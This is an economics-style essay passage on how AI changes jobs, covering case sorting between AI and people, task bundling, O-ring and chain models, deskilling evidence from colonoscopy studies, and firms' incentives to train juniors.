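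Experts can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent evidence, even though both were based partly on the same scan.

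People without specialist training may not benefit from good advice either. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but readers who saw its verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people benefited from a model mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident, so an expert who is confidently wrong is unlikely to gain much from an AI's advice.

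Having people check every case is not an easy solution. In the detector example, only five of the 860 unflagged cases are tail cases. Checking all 860 at ten minutes each would take about 143 hours, or nearly 29 hours for each tail case found. The checker would see an average of 171 routine cases for every tail case, and people's attention fades during this kind of work.

### Should a tool automate or collaborate?

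In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), Autor and Manyika, a Google executive, argue that AI can't automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time. An automation tool, such as a car's automatic gearbox, replaces the user's expertise and has to work almost perfectly. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, can be useful without being perfect because the user supplies the expertise. They think a tool that is built to automate a task but fails is also bad for collaboration.

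Their main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots. This was a correct deferral, since the autopilot couldn't fly without airspeed data. But the pilots were startled, out of practice at flying by hand and faced with at least 19 warning and caution messages. They put a working aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it.

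Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout, so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. They accept that full automation is better where it works, as it does in lifts, but they object to automation that depends on a person to prevent disaster.

A system that sorts cases seems to contradict their argument, because it automates some cases of a task and leaves others to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested such a system on fact-checking. Members of the public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. In the best design, the AI decided alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people saw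 the estimate and decided the rest.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Sorting the cases worked better than automating all of them or collaborating on all of them. The AI's advice on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but they overrode confident estimates too often. These results support Autor and Manyika's warning about poor collaboration but contradict the idea that a tool must either automate a whole task or collaborate on all of it.

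The advantage of sorting shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, would reduce the share of statements that should go to people from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's advice as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants also weren't professional fact-checkers, who might add more on the remaining cases.

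Fact-checking is also an easy setting for a handover, because each statement stands alone and the person starts from the beginning with no emergency under way. The pilots of Flight 447 had to work out what had already happened while the aircraft was falling. Office work can resemble either situation. A lawyer who receives an unusual lease before anyone has replied to the landlord can start by reading it. If an AI agent has already agreed to half the terms before it defers, the lawyer must first find out what it agreed to and why, perhaps while the landlord waits on the phone.

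## Can routine work be taken out of a job?

Handing work between software and a person takes time even when nothing has gone wrong. If it takes more time than the software saves, a firm is better off leaving the routine work with the person. How long the handover takes depends on how the tasks in a job fit together. In the 1990s, one bank gave the same technology to two departments, and the jobs in them changed in opposite directions.

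### One technology on two floors of a bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) studies a large American bank that they call Cabot. Their Boston Fed article for general readers, which has the same title and year, describes how the bank processed cheques.

Cabot already split this work by case. Downstairs, machine operators took the staples out of each batch of cheques, typed in the amounts, compared the total with the deposit slip and looked for the error if the two didn't match. About 3% of cheques went upstairs to an exceptions department, including those that overdrew an account, those the customer had asked the bank to stop, and those large enough for a clerk to verify the signature. Simple rules can find most of these cheques, so sorting was much easier for Cabot than it is for an AI system that has to recognise an unusual lease.

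The exceptions took most of the labour. The 650 people upstairs handled 65,000 exceptions a day. If those were 3% of the total, Cabot received about 2.2 million cheques a day. The work downstairs took 67 people per million cheques, or about 145 people if that figure also refers to a day's volume. On this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the two departments' staff worked on 3% of the cheques. But few of the people handling exceptions were experts. Most were high-school graduates who each dealt with one type of exception, and a cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who could make a decision.

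In 1994, Cabot began to photograph every cheque and use software to read the amounts. Staff on both floors could now look at the same cheque without passing paper around. Downstairs, managers followed a template from the equipment supplier and split the operator's job into several narrower ones. Some workers only removed staples and turned the cheques to face the same way. Others typed in amounts the software couldn't read, and in 1999 they still had to do this for 43% of cheques. "Image balancers" tracked down errors. The department now needed 53 workers per million cheques instead of 67. Compared with the old operators, staple removers earned about 5% less, at $9.51 an hour, and image balancers earned about 10% more.

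Upstairs, managers asked the clerks how to improve the work, and the clerks wanted to divide it by customer account instead of by type of exception. A customer who was short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them. Under the old division, one clerk would see an overdraft and another a stopped payment, and the bank might wrongly charge a fee for each. Cabot gave the clerks 80 hours of training so that one person could handle everything that happened on an account.

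The bank made this change before the imaging system was ready, after which 530 people could handle the 65,000 exceptions that had taken 650. A year after imaging arrived, the department had 470 people. Reorganising the work therefore accounted for two-thirds of the reduction in staff, and the technology for the rest. The clerks' average pay rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998, though inflation could account for much of that. Most also moved up a pay grade, and managers began to prefer applicants with some college education.

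Autor and colleagues think the two floors diverged mainly because of how the tasks on each floor were related. Removing staples doesn't help anyone type amounts, but knowing about a stopped payment can help a clerk make sense of an overdraft on the same account. Managers' aims also mattered, since the vice president upstairs wanted the jobs there to be more interesting. Some other banks kept their exceptions jobs narrow after they introduced imaging, so the technology didn't determine the result.

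One bank's experience doesn't show how common either outcome is, but it does show that a firm can separate routine cases from exceptions and still organise the exceptions badly. Cabot had treated each cheque as a separate case, when the clerks needed to see the whole account.

### Better work on the tasks that remain

When a firm takes a task out of a job, the worker has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model what happens if that time improves the work. The O-ring was the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In *O-ring production*, an idea the economist Michael Kremer developed in 1993, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole output:

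output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A worker who divides the day evenly achieves 0.25 on every task, so output is 0.25⁴, or about 0.0039. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.11, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the other three, and output becomes 0.11 × (1/3)³, or about 0.0041. That is 4% more, even though the machine does its task less than half as well as the worker did.

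The general condition follows from the same arithmetic, as Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* If a machine of quality θ takes over k of n tasks, output rises when

θ^k × (1/(n − k))^(n − k) > (1/n)^n.

For one task out of four, the machine needs a quality above 27/256, or about 0.105. The table gives the output of the four-task job for three machines, with the original output set at 1.

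| Tasks the machine does | Machine quality 0.11 | Machine quality 0.30 | Machine quality 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.04 | 2.84 | 8.5 |
| Two | 0.77 | 5.76 | 52 |
| Three | 0.34 | 6.91 | 187 |
| All four | 0.04 | 2.07 | 168 |

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks at once. Suppose the original output is worth $100, and automating a task at a quality of 0.30 costs $200. Automating one task leaves the firm with $84 after that cost, so it would lose money and might give up. Automating two leaves it with $176. A firm may therefore do nothing for years while machines improve, then automate half a job at once.

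The worker can also become more valuable as the machine improves, up to a point. Compared with full automation, keeping the worker on the last task adds the most at a quality of 0.75, where the gain is 27 times the original output. The gain falls to about 19 times at 0.90 and to only a quarter of the original output at 0.999, which may not cover the worker's wage. One reader of Imas's essay warned white-collar workers about this pattern, in which their value keeps rising until it suddenly collapses. All of this also assumes that customers will buy the extra output.

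The example exaggerates how much extra time helps, because few people do a task four times as well when they spend four times as long on it. If quality equals the square root of the share of time, output rises only once the machine is about 65% as good as the worker was, compared with 42% in the example. If extra time doesn't help at all, the machine has to be just as good as the worker. Software that took the ordinary leases would therefore help a lawyer do the ten strange ones better only if the lawyer hadn't had enough time for them before.

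Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still needs the worker, while a firm that automates the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas is therefore more worried about long-distance truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on AI exposure. Gans and Goldfarb likewise argue that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

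### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring model assumes that a firm can remove a task from a job and give it to a machine. Garicano and colleagues ask what it costs to do so. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. It can either help the worker with that task or do it separately, leaving the worker with the other one. If the cost of separating the tasks is low, they form a *weak bundle*, and the job shrinks. If the cost is high, they form a *strong bundle*, and the worker still provides the whole service with AI's help.

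Suppose an ordinary lease takes a lawyer 40 minutes to read and 20 minutes to advise on. If software reads the lease and the lawyer can advise after spending five minutes on a summary, the firm saves 35 minutes per lease and the bundle is weak. If the lawyer has to spend 35 minutes rereading most of the lease to give sound advice, the firm saves only five minutes, and one misunderstanding could outweigh that saving.

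Garicano and colleagues give several reasons why splitting can be expensive. Clients and regulators want to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, which is hard to settle if software drafted a document and a person signed it. Tasks may also need shared context. A customer who calls about a simple fault may turn out to have a serious problem with the whole account, so the company can't decide in advance which parts of the call to give to AI. Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. One of its managers thought constantly switching between AI and human staff would cost too much.

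Doing one task can also make someone better at another. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) gives Garicano's example, from the book *Messy Jobs*, of a bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager needs to know the results in detail to handle the client meeting. The book's test for a strong bundle of tasks is whether removing one means the rest of the job can no longer be done properly.

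Wages depend on the strength of the bundle because workers in a weak bundle put the time AI frees into their remaining tasks. Suppose 100 advisers each spend half the day on research and half in meetings. If AI takes over the research, they have time for twice as many meetings. Unless clients want that many, the advisers compete for the meetings and their pay falls. In a strong bundle, each adviser still sells the research and the meeting together, and keeps a larger share of what the client pays. Owens reports that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, which is also when wages are most likely to fall.

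Accounting seems to fit the theory. According to Silicon Continent, the US government expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall 6%. Clerks record transactions, a task that is easy to separate from other work. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. These are projections, however, and they don't isolate the effect of bundling.

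Travel agents are a weaker example. Their employment has fallen by more than 60% since its peak around 2000, as customers learned to book flights online. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the remaining agents keeping the strong part of the job, but a commenter on the Silicon Continent essay pointed out that the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left and nobody else got a raise.

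### Chains of steps with one check

Garicano and colleagues look at one task that AI can do. AI can often do several tasks in a row, and then the firm saves on handovers as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps. Someone who uses AI for a single step has to check the result. If AI does several consecutive steps, which they call an *AI chain*, the person checks only the last one. When the check finds a mistake, the AI starts the chain again. If one check takes t minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

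t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, here in minutes.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check AI's attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. On the second step, repeatedly checking AI's work would take 3.5 / 0.3, or nearly 12 minutes, while a person can do the step in six. But if AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, even though a person is better at it, because having a person do it would interrupt the chain.

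The order of steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI is worth using because one check covers both. If the good and bad steps alternate, each good step needs its own check and the firm does better without AI, even though the job's exposure score would be the same.

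The model assumes that checking the last step reveals mistakes made anywhere in the chain. That assumption can fail. In the Remote Labor Index, a picture of a redesigned bathroom looked good, but the 3D model behind it was misshapen. In the three-step example, where the check takes four minutes, the chain stops saving time if a reliable check takes more than about nine. Chains could also make tail cases harder to notice. Someone who sees only the finished advice may have no sign of an odd clause that they might have spotted in the original lease.

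To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with records of which tasks people bring to Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of an occupation's tasks, so they had a language model infer it. Tasks done with AI came in runs of 1.45 tasks on average, which is short but longer than in randomly shuffled lists. They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did, once they allowed for differences between occupation groups or types of activity. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.

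Demirer and colleagues then looked at 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. AI use was lower where the steps suited to AI were scattered. The same test on O*NET occupations found no clear effect, perhaps because a language model had supplied the order of the tasks. They acknowledge that these results are associations. The data also record only which tasks people use Claude for, and don't show whether someone checks every step or only the last. The results therefore fit the chain model but don't establish that people work this way.

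### How firms redraw jobs

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, the cost of a job is

(total skill the job needs) × (time on its tasks + time to hand the work over).

A broad job is expensive because the firm pays for all of a worker's skills, even when the worker isn't using them. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's wage while doing it. The professor still does it because finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would take even more of the professor's time.

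AI can change whether a firm splits a job, even if handovers take just as long. Suppose one task takes an hour and needs skills that cost $90 an hour, and a second takes two hours and needs different skills that cost $30 an hour. If different people do the two tasks, the first person must also spend three hours explaining their work to the second. One person with both sets of skills costs $120 an hour for three hours, or $360. Two people cost ($90 × 4) + ($30 × 2), or $420, so the firm keeps the tasks together. Now suppose AI reduces the skill needed for the first task to a level that costs $15 an hour. One person then costs $135 and two cost $120, so the firm splits the job. With other numbers, AI could make it cheaper to keep the tasks together, and Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about which will happen.

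Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, tries to explain when automation is likely to split a job and when it is likely to widen it. In this model, the most expert task in a job sets the job's wage. Automation tends to split a job around a machine if anyone can use the machine's standard inputs and outputs, but the job often gets wider if the machine works well only for someone who knows the background. AI can also change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another stopped.

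Strong bundles can also protect one worker's job while putting another's at risk. Suppose a paralegal searches case law for a lawyer. If an AI search tool works best when its user knows the client's aims, the lawyer may take over the searching. The lawyer's job then has more tasks, and the paralegal's job may disappear. Gans finds that this can happen when a bundle protects the top job. Someone who looked only at lawyers would conclude that bundling had saved jobs and would miss any losses among paralegals.

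In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans argues that studies that treat occupational boundaries as fixed miss much of AI's effect on workers, because firms may combine the tasks left after automation into broad roles or divide them among specialists, and these choices reward different skills.

Freelance work is a good place to look for early changes because clients decide what to include in each new project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related job postings asked for 3.35 different tasks on average, compared with 3.19 in other postings. The combinations of tasks differed more. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in the rest.

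Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same field and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related projects in the first 90 days. So clients were buying larger projects rather than paying much more per hour.

Some of this follows from how Chin and colleagues defined the groups. A posting counts as AI-related if it asks for AI skills or tools, and few clients wanted those before generative AI, so we should expect unusual combinations. Companies that use AI may also have bigger projects for other reasons. The study shows some tasks leaving the market. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, and writing became one of the most common uses of ChatGPT.

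Freelance projects are also a poor test of strong bundles, because a client who hires a stranger online has already found a way to separate that work from the rest of the business. The results suggest that people recombine tasks after a job is split, as one would expect from Gans's model, but they don't show how often salaried jobs are split.

### Why telephone operators lasted so long

Interdependence can delay automation for decades without preventing it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last manual exchange until 1978. The United States still had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950, according to Conversable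 Economist's *can ai tools be pro worker* (2026).

AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around telephone operators. It had to change all of these to make mechanical switching profitable, even though connecting a call seems easy to separate from other work. Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this an *integral task*. AT&T had plenty of money, understood the technology and made its own equipment, which rules out some of the usual explanations for slow adoption.

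Cost also slowed the change. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers, so manual exchanges became unmanageable in big cities first. In small towns, a few operators could still cope, and machines took much longer to become worthwhile. When a city switched over, AT&T employed far fewer operators there and more engineers, mechanics, managers and inspectors. Managers also supervised fewer people on average.

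The operators' work was closely connected to the rest of the company, but that didn't make it a strong bundle in Garicano and colleagues' sense. Once AT&T rebuilt its systems, it no longer needed a person to connect calls. An office that has trouble fitting AI into its billing or filing systems today may be in a similar position. That difficulty is a reason to expect delay, though AI software can probably spread faster than telephone exchanges did, since a firm doesn't have to install new machinery in every town.

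### Do tasks stay together because they fit, or because of law and habit?

A job's survival does not show that its tasks form a strong bundle, because the job may be badly designed. Cabot's exceptions department needed 650 people under its old division of work and 530 under a better one, and the change did not require new technology. Managers told Autor and colleagues that they had been too busy absorbing newly acquired banks to reorganise sooner.

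Some of the bank's work also remained because the law required it, not because it fitted well with workers' other tasks. Federal Reserve rules required the original paper cheque to go back to the bank that issued it, so people packed and shipped cheques that the cameras had already photographed. Autor and colleagues expected those jobs to disappear if the rules changed. In 2003, Congress gave printed copies of the images the same legal standing as the originals.

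Professional work has many rules of this kind. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* attributes radiologists' job security largely to licensing, billing rules and malpractice law. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) builds a similar limit into an economic model, in which some human checking remains however capable AI becomes, because firms can't fully delegate certification and liability. The model assumes this limit, so it isn't evidence that people will keep this work.

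The two kinds of protection end in different ways. A legislature can remove a legal barrier quickly, or leave it in place long after AI has become good enough to do the work. If tasks stay together because separating them wastes time, the protection lasts until handovers take less time, regardless of the law. Accountants probably have both kinds. The law requires someone to sign an audit, and a person who understands the client's business also audits it better. To tell how much each contributes, researchers would have to compare places or services with similar work but different rules. In a July 2026 talk, Garicano acknowledged that there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

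### Could AI take over a whole bundle?

A strong bundle is a reason to keep tasks together, but not always a reason to give them to a person. If AI could both research a client's finances and run the meeting, and each task helped with the other, that would favour giving AI both. Handing the meeting to a person would lose that benefit. Shared context between the tasks would favour giving AI both for the same reason. In the O-ring model, too, giving the last task to a person who does it worse than the machine lowers the value of all the other tasks.

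Garicano's theory allows for routine work to be taken out of a job. The talk describes an *autonomy threshold*, the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone instead of assisting a person. Messy jobs have a higher threshold, but AI could still cross it. Garicano also said that the real danger to workers is unbundling. If AI makes coordination easy, it could take most of the tasks and leave people with what the summary calls "shells of jobs", which many more workers could do for less pay. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, reads the book the same way and thinks AI may already have made it worthwhile to split some jobs.

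A commenter on Silicon Continent made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that a bundle is strong only while its tasks are hard to separate, and that an AI that remembers context from one conversation to the next would make separating them easy. On this view, Garicano's argument assumes that AI will stop improving at about its present level.

Current models don't handle context well enough to settle the question, as their failures on Epoch AI's own work showed. But their rapid gains on HiL-Bench suggest that they are getting better at asking for information they lack. Because this weakness is shrinking so quickly, it is a poor basis for predicting that jobs will be protected for long.

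Greater ability doesn't give AI the legal standing to bear responsibility. Silicon Continent points out that a company can dismiss a manager and a client can sue one, which gives other people a reason to trust the manager's decisions. The courts, registries and licences behind that trust took centuries to build, and nothing equivalent exists for AI, though Garicano accepts that it could in principle.

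Even if the law always requires a person to take responsibility, that requirement may preserve very little human work. Suppose AI reviews all two hundred leases and writes the advice, and a lawyer must sign each one. If the lawyer has to read each lease properly before signing, which takes 40 minutes, the work takes about 133 hours a year. If clients and insurers accept a two-minute look at the summary, it takes less than seven.

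## How do experts gain and keep skill if AI does the routine work?

Working on ordinary leases trains young lawyers and keeps experienced ones in practice. If software takes over those leases, juniors may never learn to handle unusual ones, and experienced lawyers may lose that skill. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rachael Bedard, a doctor who had mastered the job before AI arrived, finds AI useful but fears its effect on students and residents.

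### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can make skill harder to gain and keep in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. In many plants, a computer ran the process in normal conditions and a human operator took over when something went wrong, which required more skill than usual. But physical skills fade without use, people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. After years of watching a screen, an expert operator may have lost the skill needed to control the process.

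Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Some of this argument applies less to office work. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a lawyer with a strange lease can usually take a day to look things up. But the lawyer still has to notice that the lease is strange, which requires knowing what ordinary ones look like.

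### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

Many professionals expect to lose skills by relying on AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying on it too much. Direct evidence of skill loss is much scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study that measured it.

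That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random by date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

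A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics without the software. If the rate at such clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over those months, AI could explain only about two points of the six-point drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time.

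The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% rate before AI was introduced. A busier clinic, a different mix of patients or doctors becoming less attentive in general could have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary trends over time didn't cause the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors probably wouldn't change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors probably didn't forget how to spot adenomas in three months. They may have got used to the software's help and looked less carefully on the days without it.

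A later trial supports this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
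|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

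An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at a single centre. Doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline, and those who started with high rates improved. However, some of the researchers had helped develop the software, and three years of ordinary experience could also have improved the doctors' work. Overall, there is suggestive evidence that AI makes experts less careful when they work without it, but only weak evidence that they permanently lose skill.

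### Does AI stop beginners from learning?

The evidence about beginners is stronger, because researchers have assigned AI to learners at random. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues of about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom had unrestricted use of GPT-4 while practising mathematics. These students did 48% better than the others on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without GPT-4.

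Even brief use of AI can leave people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these problems and gave up more readily than those who had not.

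Results for adults' work are more mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, and another by Karny and colleagues that detected no loss of skill and no lasting benefit. It also notes that such experiments don't establish lasting harm. They last minutes or weeks, while a lawyer or surgeon trains for years.

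How people use AI may matter more for their skill than whether they have it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let people ask AI for help with logic puzzles and varied the cost of each request. People asked more often when requests cost less. Those who asked did worse once AI was removed, and those who put more effort into solving puzzles alone improved more. People chose whether to ask, so differences between them could explain some of these results. Scores with AI also overstated how well people would do without it, so a senior lawyer who judges juniors by their AI-assisted drafts may overestimate how much they have learned.

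*专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a clinical example from the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran. Trainees used to struggle to list a patient's possible diagnoses, and they learned from the embarrassment of leaving some out. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list. Bajaj and Sakran think a doctor who never learned to reason may be unable to learn it later, whereas one who has forgotten may relearn it.

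This may explain why AI didn't clearly harm the inexperienced doctors in Norway. The colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen, but the doctor still has to move the camera, inspect the bowel and decide what the spot is. A chatbot that supplies the answer can leave a student with nothing to work out.

### Who pays for training?

A firm may have little reason to train juniors even if it knows how. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms underinvest in general skills because a rival can hire the employee after they have paid for the training. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms avoided this problem by having juniors do routine work for clients while they learned, which covered the cost of their training. A law firm could bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

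Suppose a junior lawyer costs a firm $150,000 a year in pay and senior lawyers' time, and training takes three years. If the junior's routine work brings in $170,000 a year, the firm has made $60,000 by the end of training, even if the junior then leaves. If AI reduces the value of that work to $70,000 a year, the firm has lost $240,000 by then. Firms would still want to hire trained lawyers, but each would prefer that another firm train them.

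*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this bargain. AI takes over the simple work that trainees used to do, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and firms more to gain from advanced trainees. The result depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it.

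A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a trainee produces during T years of training. The trainee could leave at any time and earn a living from what they already know, so the firm has to teach just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future income at a rate r, the trainee's output must grow at that rate. A trainee who will eventually produce Y a year therefore starts, after some initial teaching, at Y × e^(−rT). The firm's total profit in today's money is

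T × Y × e^(−rT).

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the work starts at a lower level. Profit is highest when training lasts T = 1/r, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%, and the trainee's output then starts at Y/e. AI that can do only work below that level doesn't change the firm's plan. If AI can do more, the firm has to start trainees at a higher level and has less left to teach them.

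| Trained person's output ÷ output of a novice who just beats AI | Years of training | Firm's profit compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | 13% |

These figures leave out any increase in trained people's output, which would raise profits, and the fixed cost of recruiting and teaching, which would make firms stop training sooner. Profit falls slowly at first and then very quickly, so a firm might see little reason to change its training until AI was nearly as good as its trained staff.

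In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between how much AI raises the output of trained experts and how much it raises what AI can produce alone. If AI doubles both for legal work, the ratio between them stays the same. The model predicts trouble when AI's output alone grows faster than the experts' output, which is also when the experts' tail cases start to disappear.

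*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) finds a different risk, which can arise even if no junior loses a job. In its model, juniors acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Suppose there are 100 juniors and each expert needs five, so the best 20 experts train everyone. If AI reduces the number each expert needs to four, those 20 experts take only 80 juniors, and the other 20 juniors work for five weaker experts. Output rises at once, because more experts have the staff they need to produce and machines do some tasks better than juniors did. But a fifth of the next generation learns from weaker experts, so later growth can slow.

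The juniors would pay to stay with the best experts if they could, but they have no savings and their wages can't fall below zero. Nobody will lend to them either, because a lender can't verify or repossess skill. AI could also have the opposite effect by letting the best experts run more projects at once. If each then took eight juniors, the best 13 experts could train all 100 juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first outcome better, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on how technology changes whom juniors learn from.

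A shortage of experts may eventually lead firms to hire juniors again. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that stop hiring juniors when AI makes staff more productive, run short of seniors later, and then hire many juniors at once. People who start their careers during the freeze become a "lost cohort". In the long run, the number of juniors for each senior settles at

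share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify as seniors).

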